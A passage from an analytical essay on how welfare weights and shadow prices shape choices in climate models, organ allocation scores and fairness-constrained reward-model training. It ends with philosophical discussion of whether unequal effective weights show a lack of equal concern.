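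Nordhaus has described the exercise differently, writing in a 2013 passage that Lang quotes that if the distribution of endowments is ethically unacceptable, the maximisation is "purely algorithmic and has no compelling normative properties". The same year, he and Paul Sztorc denied that their solution shows a world planner allocating resources in the best way. On this view, the weights are a device for computing a market outcome and reflect what each region can afford. Alan Manne, who helped build the MERGE model, called the weights "dollar voting rights".

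This reply is right about the theorem. If Africa and the United States swapped incomes, their weights would swap too, so someone can use the weights without believing that Americans matter more. But the reply does not justify recommending the resulting carbon price. An unregulated market would not produce that price, so governments have to choose one.

Efficiency does not single out the Negishi price either. Lang shows that when transfers are impossible, many policies are efficient, but only one of them, the Negishi solution, sets the same carbon price in every region. Some economists answer that governments can maximise efficiency first and redistribute afterwards. Lang replies that the efficient amount of abatement generally depends on who has the money, because richer people are willing to pay more for it.

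The original reason for the weights has also partly disappeared. Budolfson, Anthoff and colleagues (2021), in *Utilitarian benchmarks for emissions and pledges promote equity, climate and development*, point out that the 2010 version of RICE does not allow capital to move between regions. Nordhaus kept the weights there so that the maximisation would still simulate a market. The weights are no longer needed to prevent transfers, but they still affect the carbon price.

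### Equal weights with explicit constraints

Lang first chooses an objective on ethical grounds, in this case the sum of everyone's utility with equal weights, and then separately states what the planner cannot do. Negishi weights combine these two steps.

Lang's simplest model has a rich North and a poor South. Region i has an endowment Wᵢ, pays Cᵢ(Aᵢ) for its own abatement Aᵢ, and suffers climate damage Dᵢ(A), which falls as total abatement A rises. Without transfers, the region's consumption is

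Xᵢ = Wᵢ − Cᵢ(Aᵢ) − Dᵢ(A).

If the region has nᵢ people, each with a weight of αᵢ and consumption of xᵢ = Xᵢ/nᵢ, the Lagrangian is

L = Σnᵢαᵢu(Xᵢ/nᵢ) − Σλᵢ(Xᵢ − Wᵢ + Cᵢ(Aᵢ) + Dᵢ(A)).

Each region has its own multiplier because each must live within its own budget. At the optimum, a small change in Xᵢ leaves L unchanged, which gives

λᵢ = αᵢu′(xᵢ).

This is the shadow value of the region's consumption, or how much one more dollar there would raise the objective. With equal weights it is the marginal utility, so it is higher in the South. With Negishi weights it is 1 in both regions.

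The same step for abatement gives

λᵢCᵢ′(Aᵢ) = −ΣⱼλⱼDⱼ′(A).

The left side is the cost of the last tonne that region i abates, and the right side is the damage that abating it prevents across all regions. Both sides use the shadow values to convert dollars into welfare, so the choice of weights affects the carbon price even when no transfer is possible.

Suppose the North and the South have equal populations, with consumption of $40,000 and $10,000 per person. If utility is the logarithm of consumption, an extra dollar adds four times as much utility in the South. Each tonne abated in either region prevents $10 of damage in the North and $30 in the South. The cost of abating one more tonne rises equally fast in both regions, and climate policy has too little effect on consumption to change either region's marginal utility noticeably.

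| Weights and constraints | North's carbon price | South's carbon price | Total abatement (first row = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negishi weights, no transfers | $40 | $40 | 100 |
| Equal weights, no transfers, one price | $52 | $52 | 130 |
| Equal weights, no transfers, regional prices | $130 | $32.50 | 203 |
| Equal weights, transfers allowed | $40 | $40 | 100 |

With Negishi weights, abating a tonne is worth the $40 of damage it prevents. With equal weights, the South's $30 of that damage counts as much as $120 in the North. Adding the North's $10 makes the tonne worth 130 Northern dollars, or 32.50 Southern ones, which are the regional prices in the third row. If the price must be uniform, the two regions share the extra abatement equally, so a dollar of cost counts for 2.5 Northern dollars on average and the price is 130/2.5, or $52.

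In the last row, the planner first moves $15,000 per person from North to South. An extra dollar then matters equally everywhere, and the price returns to $40. In this example, the Negishi price is the one an equal-weight planner would choose after equalising incomes. Budolfson and colleagues similarly object that benchmarks that minimise total dollar cost can be read as assuming large transfers that are not happening.

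Equal weights do not always raise the carbon price. If the North would save $30 per tonne and the South $10, the Negishi price would still be $40, but the uniform price under equal weights would fall to $28. Lang proves that equal weights give the higher uniform price if and only if

D′_S/D′_N > C″_N/C″_S.

The left side compares the South's benefit from another tonne of abatement with the North's, and the right side compares their shares of the cost. C″ measures how steeply a region's abatement costs rise, and a region with steeper costs does less of the extra abatement.

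The condition holds exactly when the South wants a higher uniform price than the North. In the original example, the South's own best uniform price is $60 and the North's is $20. The Negishi price is the plain average of the two, $40. Equal weights give $52 because the South's preferred price then counts four times as much as the North's.

### The results in RICE

Lang ran the 2010 version of RICE three ways, all without transfers between regions. The prices below are for 2025, in 2022 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide.

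| | Negishi weights | Equal weights, one price | Equal weights, regional prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price in the United States | $25 | $29 | $338 |
| Price in the European Union | $25 | $29 | $199 |
| Price in China | $25 | $29 | $32 |
| Price in India | $25 | $29 | $10 |
| Price in Africa | $25 | $29 | $5 |
| Total industrial emissions, 2005–2595 (billion tonnes) | 3,815 | 3,629 | 3,032 |
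| Peak warming | 3.00°C | 2.93°C | 2.60°C |

Before rounding, the uniform price is about 15% higher with equal weights than with Negishi weights. With equal weights and regional prices, emissions are 21% lower than in the Negishi solution. These figures are for a 1.5% annual discount rate on future utility. At 0.1%, the rate in the British government's Stern Review, the differences rise to 21% for the uniform price and 27% for emissions. The discount rate affects the uniform price more than the regional weights do, since lowering it raises the Negishi price from $25 to $100.

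Africa explains most of the difference between the two uniform prices. It has the largest climate damage relative to its economy, and its population grows fastest, so more people will live there when the damage occurs. The best uniform price for Africa in 2025 would be $64, compared with $30 for the United States and $7 for Russia. Negishi weights give Africa the least weight, although it has the most to gain from a higher price.

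Lang checked this by setting Africa's weight to zero in the equal-weight model. The carbon price then nearly matched the Negishi price, and peak warming returned to 3.00°C. Peak warming also returned to that level when Lang kept Africa's weight but gave Africa the same temperature damage function as the United States. The 15% figure therefore depends heavily on how one model estimates African damages.

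A region's preferred price depends on more than its wealth. The European Union's best uniform price is $63, almost the same as Africa's, partly because the EU's abatement costs rise steeply and other regions would do more of the extra abatement. Africa's rapid economic growth also works against the main result. It makes future Africans richer, so each dollar of their losses counts for less under equal weights.

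With regional prices, total emissions are lower because richer regions cut more than the three poorest regions add. Africa's price falls to $5 and its emissions rise, as do those of the two next-poorest regions. The four poorest regions are better off in every period than under Negishi weights. Rich regions lose overall because they pay for more abatement, although every region consumes more after 2150.

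### Equal weights as a benchmark for national pledges

Budolfson and colleagues propose judging the fairness of countries' climate pledges against a benchmark that uses equal weights and regional carbon prices. Their comparison policy also uses equal weights but requires a single carbon price, so the difference between the two comes entirely from that stated constraint. They chose a discount rate of 0.8% so that warming would peak at 2°C under the benchmark.

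With a single carbon price, the three poorest regions are worse off for decades than they would be with no carbon price. With regional prices, they are better off than with no carbon price, and peak warming is lower than under the single price. Every region's initial pledge under the Paris Agreement allowed more emissions than the benchmark, and the American and European pledges allowed far more. A second climate model, FUND, gave different numbers but the same broad pattern.

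Budolfson and colleagues call the benchmark "ethically minimal" because it assumes little more than that everyone's interests count equally and that losing a dollar hurts a poor person more than a rich one. Some critics will find it too minimal, since it doesn't directly account for who caused past emissions. The researchers acknowledge this, but note that countries with high past emissions tend to be rich now, so the benchmark requires more of them anyway.

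Most estimates of the social cost of carbon, the damage from one more tonne of emissions, still count a dollar of losses the same in every region. Equity weights would value each region's losses by its marginal utility, which is Lang's shadow value under equal welfare weights. In *Normative Aspects in Modeling the Urgency of Climate Policy*, Zito Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters (2026) examined 515 studies with original estimates. Almost 40% of those published between 2000 and 2005 used equity weights, but fewer than 5% of those from 2020 to 2025 did. One study they cite found that equity weights can raise the estimate eightfold.

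### Why this does not contradict duality

Nordhaus's model and Lang's equal-weight version both rule out transfers, yet they yield different recommended carbon prices. Even when Lang also requires a single price, so that both effects of the Negishi weights are explicit constraints, that price differs from Nordhaus's. Moving a constraint into the weights can therefore change decisions that the constraint itself does not restrict.

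Duality guarantees only that if a planner replaces a constraint with that constraint's own multipliers, the original choice is still among the best. Other weights may also make the planner obey the constraint, but they may change the rest of the choice.

In the two-region example, the multipliers for the ban on transfers leave the weights on utility equal. They add a charge of 1 unit of utility for each dollar consumed in the North and 4 for each dollar consumed in the South. Moving a dollar south would add 4 units of utility there and remove 1 in the North, but the charges would change by the same amounts, so the planner would gain nothing. The planner values damage and abatement costs at the same rates, which again gives carbon prices of $130 and $32.50.

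The uniform-price rule also has a multiplier, which adds a charge of 78 per tonne to the North's abatement and a bonus of 78 per tonne to the South's. At a price of $52, the North's last tonne costs 52 + 78 = 130, which equals its benefit. The South's last tonne costs 4 × 52 = 208, which equals the benefit of 130 plus the bonus of 78. So both constraints can be written as multipliers without changing the price of $52.

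Negishi weights remove the gain from transfers in another way, by rescaling utility, which also changes how much climate damage counts. A dollar of flood damage in the South counted four times as much as a dollar of abatement cost in the North under equal weights, but counts the same under Negishi weights. Negishi weights are the right effective weights for the market outcome, but the equal-weight planner had chosen a different one.

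Each policy is efficient only while transfers between the regions are banned. Without the ban, a planner maximising a weighted sum of utilities would not choose either policy, whatever positive weights it used. With carbon prices of $130 in the North and $32.50 in the South, the North could abate one tonne less and pay the South $80 to abate one tonne more. The North would save $50 and the South would gain $47.50, with total emissions unchanged. At a uniform price of $52, the last tonne abated costs $52 but prevents only $40 of damage, so both regions could gain from abating less if one compensated the other.

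## How are shadow prices used to run allocations and train models?

Negishi weights changed the recommended carbon price because they differed from the multipliers of the constraint they replaced. A method for allocating donated kidneys does use the constraints' own multipliers, converting them into points that can rank patients who join the waiting list later.

### Turning minimum shares into points

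Farias, Trichakis and Bertsimas, in *Fairness, Efficiency, and Flexibility in Organ Allocation for Kidney Transplantation*, look for a national scoring formula that gains as many years of life as possible while guaranteeing groups of patients a minimum share of the transplants. They start with a linear programme on past data. Let v(p,k) be the extra years that patient p can expect to live with kidney k, and let x(p,k) be 1 if p gets k and 0 otherwise. The problem is to

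maximise Σ v(p,k) · x(p,k)

subject to these conditions:

- Each kidney goes to at most one patient, and each patient gets at most one kidney.
- Each protected group G gets at least a share s_G of all transplants.

Letting x take values between 0 and 1 makes the problem linear, so suitable multipliers exist. If μ_G is the multiplier on group G's minimum share, moving the group conditions into the objective changes the value of a match to

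v(p,k) + Σ_G μ_G · (1[p ∈ G] − s_G),

where 1[p ∈ G] is 1 if the patient belongs to G and 0 otherwise. With a minimum share of 35%, a transplant to a member gains 0.65μ_G and a transplant to anyone else loses 0.35μ_G, so membership is worth μ_G in total. The rule is about numbers of transplants, so its price is in life years per transplant and works as an additive bonus, like the bonus on B's time under an equal-time rule.

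Suppose there are 100 kidneys and two groups of patients. In the larger group, the patient who would benefit most gains 11.9 years, the next 11.8, and so on in steps of 0.1. In the smaller group, the gains start at 8.9 years and fall in the same steps. The total gain is highest when 65 kidneys go to the larger group and 35 to the smaller. If the smaller group must get at least 45, the last patient treated there gains 4.5 years, while the last in the larger group gains 6.5. The multiplier is therefore about 2, and adding two years to the score of every patient in the smaller group gives the required division.

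A working allocation system can't use these adjusted values directly. Policymakers limit what a score may take into account, and race, for example, may appear in a fairness constraint but not in the formula. The last step therefore fits a point system to the adjusted values, using only permitted criteria such as expected life years, time on dialysis and how hard it is to find the patient a compatible kidney:

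score(p,k) = w₁f₁(p,k) + w₂f₂(p,k) + … + w_m f_m(p,k).

Each f is one of the criteria, and the weights w are those that bring the scores closest to the adjusted values. If members of a protected group tend to have spent longer on dialysis, for example, the points for time on dialysis will include part of their bonus.

Farias and colleagues compared a score designed this way with one that US policymakers had recently proposed, using the same criteria and fairness constraints. In a simulation with data from 2008, their score gained 37,092 life years, 8% more than the official proposal's 34,290. Relaxing some of the constraints raised the total to as much as 44,300. Those constraints therefore reduced the gain by up to 7,200 life years, much more than the 2,802 added by the better formula.

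The designed score met the group shares only roughly. African-American patients received 33.3% of the transplants, compared with 35.7% under the official proposal. Some error is likely with any formula of this kind, because the permitted criteria can only approximate a bonus for group membership. The linear programme also assigns all the kidneys at once, whereas a score ranks patients for each kidney as it arrives, with no information about later kidneys.

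Frozen prices can also go out of date. In the example with 100 kidneys, suppose the next year's patients in the smaller group are sicker, so that each would gain one year less from a transplant. If the formula still uses the old bonus of two years, the group gets 40 kidneys instead of 45. Restoring its share would take a bonus of three years.

### How the United States sets its weights

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs organ allocation in the United States, has been moving from fixed classes of patients to continuous distribution, which uses a single score for each patient and organ. The planned kidney score has ten attributes, grouped into medical urgency, survival after the transplant, biology, patient access and ease of placement, according to OPTN's *Kidney Committee Meeting Summary* (2025) for June. Each attribute has a weight and a rating scale, which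 turns a patient's circumstances into a number.

OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025) defines weights as the "relative importance or priority" of each attribute, but the kidney committee also treated them as something to tune. OPTN's *Kidney Committee Meeting Summary* (2023) describes work with MIT researchers to find the weights that would best achieve the system's goals, with attention to travel distances, transplant rates for children and access for patients who are hard to match. This resembles the logic of shadow prices, in which a weight is whatever number produces the required results.

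Faster simulation made such a search practical. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* reports that a new algorithm cut the time to simulate a year of kidney allocation from over six hours to about 15 seconds. Testing a thousand sets of weights now takes about four hours instead of more than eight months. Committee members could explore the results on an interactive website. But the new kidney score has not replaced the old classes, and OPTN's *Kidney Committee Meeting Summary* (2025) for July lists the project as paused.

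Lungs have had such a score since 2023. Valapour and colleagues explain that OPTN first inferred weights from people's choices in several rounds of exercises. These gave 15% of the score to biology and 20% to patient access, which mainly means priority for children. The lung committee then asked for further modelling before settling the weights for urgency, survival and placement. The second and third columns below come from OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*.

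| Part of the lung score | Original weight | Weight since May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survival on the waiting list | 25% | 23.6% |
| Survival after the transplant | 25% | 23.6% |
| Biology (blood type, antibodies, height) | 15% | 14.2% |
| Patient access (children, past living donors) | 25% | 23.6% |
| Placement efficiency | 10% | 15% |

The change began when a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), found that hospitals and organ agencies were placing organs outside the official order more often, and that the rise coincided with the new lung score. In response to an HRSA directive, OPTN's board approved the new weights as an emergency measure on 20 November 2025 (OPTN, 2026). OPTN's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* lists the aims as shorter travel distances, simpler logistics and better compliance.

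All the other weights fell by the same proportion, so the trade-offs between them did not change, but distance now counts for more relative to each of them. The full range of placement points used to offset 40% of the range for survival on the waiting list, and now it offsets 64%. A cap on the average distance that lungs travel would have the same kind of effect, because its multiplier would penalize distance for every patient and leave the medical terms unchanged. But OPTN's summary of the change gives no numerical target for distance, so the extra five points look like a weight that the board chose directly rather than a shadow price calculated from a constraint.

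The Lung Transplant Foundation points out that the lung committee had voted unanimously against changing the score. In public comments, directors of lung transplant programmes in California and Washington wrote that the change gives more priority to geography and will reduce access for their patients. Another commenter, who works at an OPTN member institution, first objected and then partly changed his mind, noting that the medical attributes keep their relative weights. He is right that the weights are preserved, so two patients at the same distance from a donor keep the same order (apart from changes to the points for young children). The directors are also right, because a sicker patient far away can now lose a lung to a healthier one nearby.

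### Raising a price until the rule holds

The lung board raised a weight after seeing a result it did not want. Dual ascent makes such adjustments systematically. After each choice, it changes each multiplier in proportion to how badly that choice breaks the corresponding rule. Barthakur and Chamon used this loop for training.

For the divided hour with an equal-utility rule, the update is

μ ← μ + η(u_A − u_B),

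where η is the step size. If A is ahead, μ rises, which lowers A's weight of 1 − μ and raises B's weight of 1 + μ. If B is ahead, μ falls. With a step size of 0.2, the first rounds are:

| Round | μ | Weights (A, B) | Minutes (A, B) | Utilities (A, B) | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 54, 6 | 2.85, 0.32 | 2.53 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.49, 1.51 | 29.5, 30.5 | 2.10, 0.71 | 1.39 |
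| 3 | 0.784 | 0.22, 1.78 | 7.0, 53.0 | 1.02, 0.94 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.801 | 0.20, 1.80 | 5.9, 54.1 | 0.945, 0.949 | −0.004 |

The first update adds 0.2 × 2.53 = 0.506 to the multiplier, and the second adds 0.2 × 1.39 = 0.278. In round 4 the multiplier is slightly too high and B is just ahead, so the next update lowers it to 0.800, the value found algebraically.

This works because the reweighted problem sets an upper bound on the best equal-utility total, and raising μ slightly lowers that bound at a rate equal to the gap between A and B. The procedure therefore lowers the bound from 3.16 in round 1 to 2.11 and then 1.90. The name "ascent" comes from problems that minimise a cost, where the bound lies below the answer and the procedure raises it towards the answer.

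With a step size of η = 0.5, the first update would take μ to 1.26 and make A's weight negative, so A would get no time in the second round. In later rounds, μ would keep swinging from one side of 0.8 to the other without settling.

A multiplier on a floor follows the same procedure but cannot fall below zero. If B must have a utility of at least 0.6 and the multiplier starts at 2, B's weight is 3 and each principal gets half an hour. B's utility is 0.71, which is 0.11 above the floor, so the multiplier falls. If the floor were 0.2, B would be above it with equal weights, and a multiplier that started at zero would stay there.

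Dual ascent doesn't require anyone to know the right weights in advance, and it can keep adjusting them when circumstances change. If A's factor rose from 3 to 6 after round 4, the gap would open again and push the multiplier up towards its new value of 0.946. With a smaller step of 0.05, the multiplier would reach that value in three updates. A frozen point system would stay at 0.8. Dual ascent also has a drawback, since B is worse off until the multiplier catches up.

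### Fairness constraints in a reward model

Developers often train language models using a reward model, which scores possible responses. The reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. For each pair, it assigns a probability p to the response the person chose, and ordinary training minimises the average of −log p. If some groups supply most of the choices, the reward model may predict their preferences better than other people's.

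The FARO method in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) adds group constraints to this training and sets their multipliers by dual ascent. Its simplest version enforces demographic parity. Let q_i be the average of p for group i, and let group 1 be the reference. Every other group's q_i must be within a tolerance γ_i of q₁. Comparing every pair of groups is unnecessary, because two groups that are each close to the reference can't be far from each other.

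Each tolerance has an upper and a lower limit, with a multiplier for each. When group i is behind, the relevant update is

λ_i ← λ_i + η(q₁ − q_i − γ_i),

with λ_i kept between zero and a cap R. Suppose that q₁ is 0.70, q_i is 0.60, the tolerance is 0.02 and η is 1. The multiplier then rises by 0.08. If further training brings q_i up to 0.69, the gap is inside the tolerance by 0.01 and the multiplier falls by 0.01.

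The multiplier determines how strongly each example influences training. If group i supplies a fraction π_i of the data, an example from that group has 1 + λ_i p/π_i times its ordinary influence. With λ_i = 0.08, π_i = 0.1 and p = 0.6, the factor is 1.48. If the reference group supplies the other 90% of the data, a typical example from it has a factor of about 0.94. The weights change more for the smaller group because the constraint compares group averages, and each example makes up more of a smaller group's average.

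FARO's weights therefore come from true multipliers, but they enforce a smoothed version of the rule. Choi and colleagues constrain average probabilities because the number of correct rankings changes in jumps, so gradient-based training cannot optimize it directly. They describe the gap in average probabilities as an upper bound on the true disparity, but groups with equal averages can still have different shares of correct rankings. For example, p could be 0.6 for every pair in one group, and 0.85 for two thirds of the pairs and 0.10 for the rest in another. Both groups average 0.6, but the model ranks every pair correctly in the first and only two thirds of them in the second.

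If a constraint needs a multiplier above the cap R, the procedure stops raising the multiplier and the violation remains. Choi and colleagues prove a bound on the final violation, made up of the error in each round of training, a term that grows with R and shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, and a term that shrinks with the square root of the size of the smallest group. Four times as much data from that group would halve the last term. The bound applies to a model whose parameters are averaged over all rounds. Averaging a neural network's parameters does not generally average its behaviour, so the bound is weaker than the guarantees for rich classes of non-convex models.

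The cleanest test of the constraint uses US census data on employment rather than language data. FARO reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.037 with an ordinary classifier to 0.007, while accuracy rose from 87.7% to 88.9%.

For language models, Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM, a dataset of people's preferences that also records their social and demographic attributes. They tested the reward models on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. Some of the questions are deliberately ambiguous, and their correct answer is that there is not enough information.

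| Model | Bias, original | Bias, FARO with parity | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, FARO with parity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.7 | 6.8 | 63.9% | 63.2% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 42.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.4 | 9.1 | 59.0% | 59.2% |

These figures are for the ambiguous questions. Two other constraints also lowered bias in all three models. One compares groups separately for correct and incorrect rankings, and the other compares them within levels of an attribute that may legitimately matter, such as age. In a second test, the FARO reward model picked from ten generated responses. For Gemma, the chosen responses' average toxicity was 19% to 46% of the level without reranking, depending on the constraint. For the other two models, it was above 90% of that level.

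It is hard to tell how much of this improvement comes from the multipliers, because the BBQ baseline is the original language model, not a reward model trained on the same preferences without constraints. The PRISM data may account for part of the change. The constraint and the test also concern different people, since parity on PRISM is about how well the model predicts the choices of the people who gave the preferences, while BBQ measures stereotypes about the people described in the questions. Choi and colleagues also prove that a fairer reward model leads to a language model at least about as fair after fine-tuning, but these two benchmarks used the reward model only to choose among answers.

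### Weights that follow past results

*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) describes a related method for training language models that has no explicit constraint but raises a group's weight when the model has served that group badly. The method is for groups that want to train one model together without sharing their preference data. A central server generates answers and sends them to each group. Each group runs a predictor that scores how well each answer matches the group's opinions, and the server combines the groups' scores into one reward.

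APPA keeps a running record h_g of each group's average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. After each round it replaces h_g with 0.8 times the old value plus 0.2 times the latest average. The group's adaptive weight is

α_g = exp((1 − h_g)/T) / Σ_j exp((1 − h_j)/T), with T = 0.1.

If two groups have records of 0.8 and 0.7, their weights are 0.27 and 0.73. A group whose record is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight.

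The server then combines the rewards r_g from N groups as log((1/N) Σ exp(α_g r_g)). A small increase in group g's reward raises this in proportion to α_g exp(α_g r_g), which is the group's effective weight. If the two groups' current rewards are also 0.8 and 0.7, the effective weights are in the ratio 1 to 3.7. The exponential gives slightly more weight to a group whose current reward is higher, which works against the method's purpose. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that the worse-served group may therefore not get the larger weight on every answer. When the groups' rewards are nearly equal, the server uses a plain average instead.

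An APPA weight differs from a multiplier because it depends on the size of the gap, so the weights can settle while a gap remains. A multiplier keeps rising for as long as its constraint is violated, so it can settle only when the rule holds. Suppose a system divided the hour by applying the adaptive weights directly to A's and B's utilities, both measured as fractions of A's maximum of 3. It would settle at about 13 minutes for A and 47 for B, with utilities of 1.40 and 0.88. B's weight would then be 5.7 times A's, which is the ratio the remaining gap produces. Halving T would bring the division to about 10 and 50 minutes, so T determines how much inequality remains. Dual ascent would continue to 6 and 54 minutes.

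In this simplified form, the heuristic has an exact interpretation. The weights are the slopes of

−T log Σ exp(−h_g/T),

a smooth approximation to the lowest value of h_g. A system that follows them is therefore maximising a fixed objective that lies between the average and maximin, like the formulas that give priority to the worse off. It belongs to a family of rules that Park and colleagues proposed for language models in 2024. The full method adds the exponential in the combined reward and the switch to a plain average, so it matches this objective only roughly.

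Srewa and colleagues tested APPA on two collections of survey questions. In GlobalQA the groups are countries, and in OQA they are American demographic groups, such as Protestants, Republicans and people earning over $100,000. The model had either to predict how a group's answers would be distributed or to rank the options by popularity. The comparisons were a plain average of the groups' rewards and a "min" rule that counts only the lowest. The results for Gemma-2-2B, with each cell showing the average score across groups and then the worst group's score, were:

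| Task | Plain average | Min | APPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GlobalQA, distribution | 0.839, 0.812 | 0.834, 0.808 | 0.861, 0.843 |
| GlobalQA, ranking | 0.469, 0.359 | 0.475, 0.420 | 0.511, 0.461 |
| OQA, distribution | 0.860, 0.823 | 0.858, 0.828 | 0.872, 0.842 |
| OQA, ranking | 0.518, 0.309 | 0.500, 0.312 | 0.503, 0.315 |

The worst group gains most in the second row, where its score rises 28%, from 0.359 to 0.461. But the untrained model already scored 0.434 there, so much of that gain comes from avoiding the damage done by training on the plain average. In the other rows, the worst group gains between 2% and 4%. However, the min rule gave the worst group a slightly higher score than APPA did on the OQA ranking task for two other models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-0.6B. It also gave Qwen a higher average score on the OQA distribution task, 0.823 against 0.780.

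The min rule resembles maximin, but it can lose on the worst group's score because it takes the lowest reward on each answer, while the test uses each group's average over all questions. The group that fares worst can differ from one answer to the next. Training also finds only an approximate optimum, and a reward that depends on only one group for each answer gives the model less to learn from. The targets are approximate too, because each group's "opinions" are the output of a predictor trained on survey data. If that predictor is wrong, a group can have a high score and still be badly served.

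## Do unequal weights show a lack of equal concern?

Methods for allocating organs and training models often work by changing how much each person's or group's benefits count. A sceptic could argue that a system that does this does not show its principals equal concern, whatever rule it follows. For the equal-utility rule, which gives A 6 minutes of the hour and B 54, the argument has three premises:

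1. The system makes the same choice as one that counts a unit of B's utility for nine times as much as a unit of A's.
2. Concern for a principal consists in the trade-offs one would make on that principal's behalf.
3. To show A and B equal concern is to count a unit of utility the same whichever of them gets it.

If all three are true, the system shows more concern for B than for A. Lang reports an objection of the same form to Negishi weights, namely that they treat welfare as more valuable in richer regions.

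### How far the choices match

The first premise is true of the divided hour, although similar claims fail for problems in which no weights reproduce the constrained choice. But the argument needs the weights to match more than one choice, because the second premise concerns the trade-offs a system would make, including in situations that have not arisen. The ratio of nine to one does not hold in all of those situations, since it rises to 36 to one if A's factor doubles.

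Philosophers who compare moral theories usually ask for a closer match. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Consequentializing*, one theory is the counterpart of another only if both give the same or nearly the same verdicts in every possible world. By that standard, fixed weights of 1 and 9 are not a counterpart of the equal-utility rule.

The sceptic could look for a formula that matches the rule more widely. One candidate is

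u_A + u_B − |u_A − u_B|,

which subtracts the gap between A and B from their total, whoever is ahead. This equals twice the lower of the two utilities, so a system that maximises it follows maximin. It divides the hour as the rule does, whatever A's and B's factors are. As before, matching the rule in the shared service too takes a penalty of more than twice the gap.

Both versions of the formula treat A and B alike, since swapping their utilities leaves the score unchanged. The sceptic can therefore point to weights that favour B but match the rule in only one situation, or to a formula that matches the rule in many situations but favours neither principal.

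### Same verdicts, different reasons

The second premise implies that the reasons behind a choice make no difference to concern. Moral philosophers have debated a similar idea. Consequentialism, in its simplest form, is the view that an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. Other theories may forbid lies even when a lie would do some good. In *Consequentializing moral theories*, the philosopher Douglas Portmore explains how to turn such theories into consequentialist ones. The consequentialist version evaluates outcomes using whatever the original theory treats as relevant to whether an act is right. A ban on lying then becomes the view that each person should regard her own lies as infinitely bad. Moving an equality rule into an objective is a similar step, though the penalty for breaking the rule is usually finite.

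The philosopher James Dreier holds that the two versions of a theory are the same view in different notation. Schroeder discusses Dreier's example in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*. Rawls held that equality does not make an outcome good, but helps make the act that produces it right. Suppose someone else says equality does make outcomes good, but always agrees with Rawls about what to do. Dreier thinks the two would soon realise that they had no disagreement.

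If Dreier is right, a designer cannot answer the sceptic by citing the stated reasons for an equality rule. But his view does not support the sceptic's conclusion either. If the constrained system and the reweighted one differ only in notation, then a system with weights of 0.2 and 1.8 is equally well described as one that counts A and B the same and obeys an equality rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares Dreier's view to giving the temperature of boiling water as 100 degrees Celsius or 212 degrees Fahrenheit. Dreier accepts that the translation works in both directions, so someone who agrees with him has no reason to treat the unequal weights as the system's real weights.

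Portmore rejects Dreier's view because a utilitarian, a Kantian and someone who bases morality on agreement could all approve exactly the same acts and still disagree about why those acts are right. Schroeder also rejects it, using a theory described by Robert Nozick that tells us to maximise the happiness of all living beings but never sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees, and one being's gain can make up for another's loss, while the ban only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden. Schroeder thinks that, because the two parts have different grounds and structures, someone who accepts the theory can reasonably say that only happiness measures how good an outcome is. A system that maximises total utility under an equality rule has the same structure.

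The difference is clearest in what Schroeder calls "better-but-wrong" actions, which a theory forbids even though their outcomes are better than those of some permitted alternatives. At the equal-utility division, moving one minute from B to A would raise the total by 0.067. This is an improvement under the constrained system's objective, but the rule forbids it. Under the weighted system's objective, with weights of 0.2 and 1.8, the same move is a very slight loss. Neither system moves the minute, but only the constrained system's designer has reason to regret this and look for another way to benefit A.

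The order of explanation also differs. The philosophers E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross argued that if breaking a promise is bad, it is bad because it is wrong. Some consequentialists reply that it is wrong because it is bad. The order is easier to settle for effective weights. A designer who adopts the equal-utility rule can find B's weight of 1.8 only by working out which division makes the utilities equal, whereas a designer who thinks B matters more would start with the weight and use it to work out the division.

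People can also read values into a formula that nobody holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on economic justice discusses a standard measure of a planner's aversion to inequality, which is how much total income the planner would give up to make incomes equal. Suppose two people have incomes of $90,000 and $10,000, and each has utility equal to the square root of income. Their total utility would be the same if each had $40,000, so a planner who maximises total utility would accept a 20% fall in total income to make incomes equal. Yet this planner attaches no value to equality of utility. The 20% comes from how people benefit from money, just as the nine-to-one ratio comes partly from how A and B benefit from time.

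Some verdicts may have no consequentialist counterpart. Suppose a system must give an indivisible prize to A or to B and cannot toss a coin. An equal-utility rule forbids both options, but a rule that maximises a score permits at least one, because one or both must score highest. Campbell Brown has raised this difficulty for moral theories on which every available act can be wrong. Dreier replies that such theories are implausible, but a designer who adopts a strict equality rule can easily create such a case. Paul Hurley goes further and argues that no consequentialist theory can fully reproduce even standard views such as Kantian ethics.

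Translation can still be useful. Colyvan, Cox and Steele represent theories of duty in consequentialist form so that they can apply decision theory to them, but they acknowledge that their models misrepresent or obscure the theories' justifications. Effective weights have the same limitation, since they can predict a system's choice without explaining it.

The choice of notation may also change what people do. Schroeder's example is the disability-adjusted life year, a measure of lost health that economists use to compare treatments. Christopher Murray, who helped design it, proposed adding only ethical values with broad and well-founded support. He found much evidence that people care how health is distributed, but the evidence conflicted on the details, so he left distribution out. Schroeder thinks this default has probably made health policy less sensitive to distribution than many policymakers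 would want. Similarly, a designer who passes on the weights 1 and 9 without the equality rule gives the next designer no reason to update them.

### Claims instead of benefits

The third premise is the utilitarian account of equal concern, and Nagel and Dworkin describe alternatives to it. John Broome's account of fairness is even further from weighing benefits. Broome holds that fairness requires "proportionality in the satisfaction of claims" rather than maximising anything. A claim is a reason to give someone a good because one owes it to that person. Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly* that not every need creates a claim. Someone who needs an onion for dinner might have a claim on a neighbour she has helped, but hardly on anyone else.

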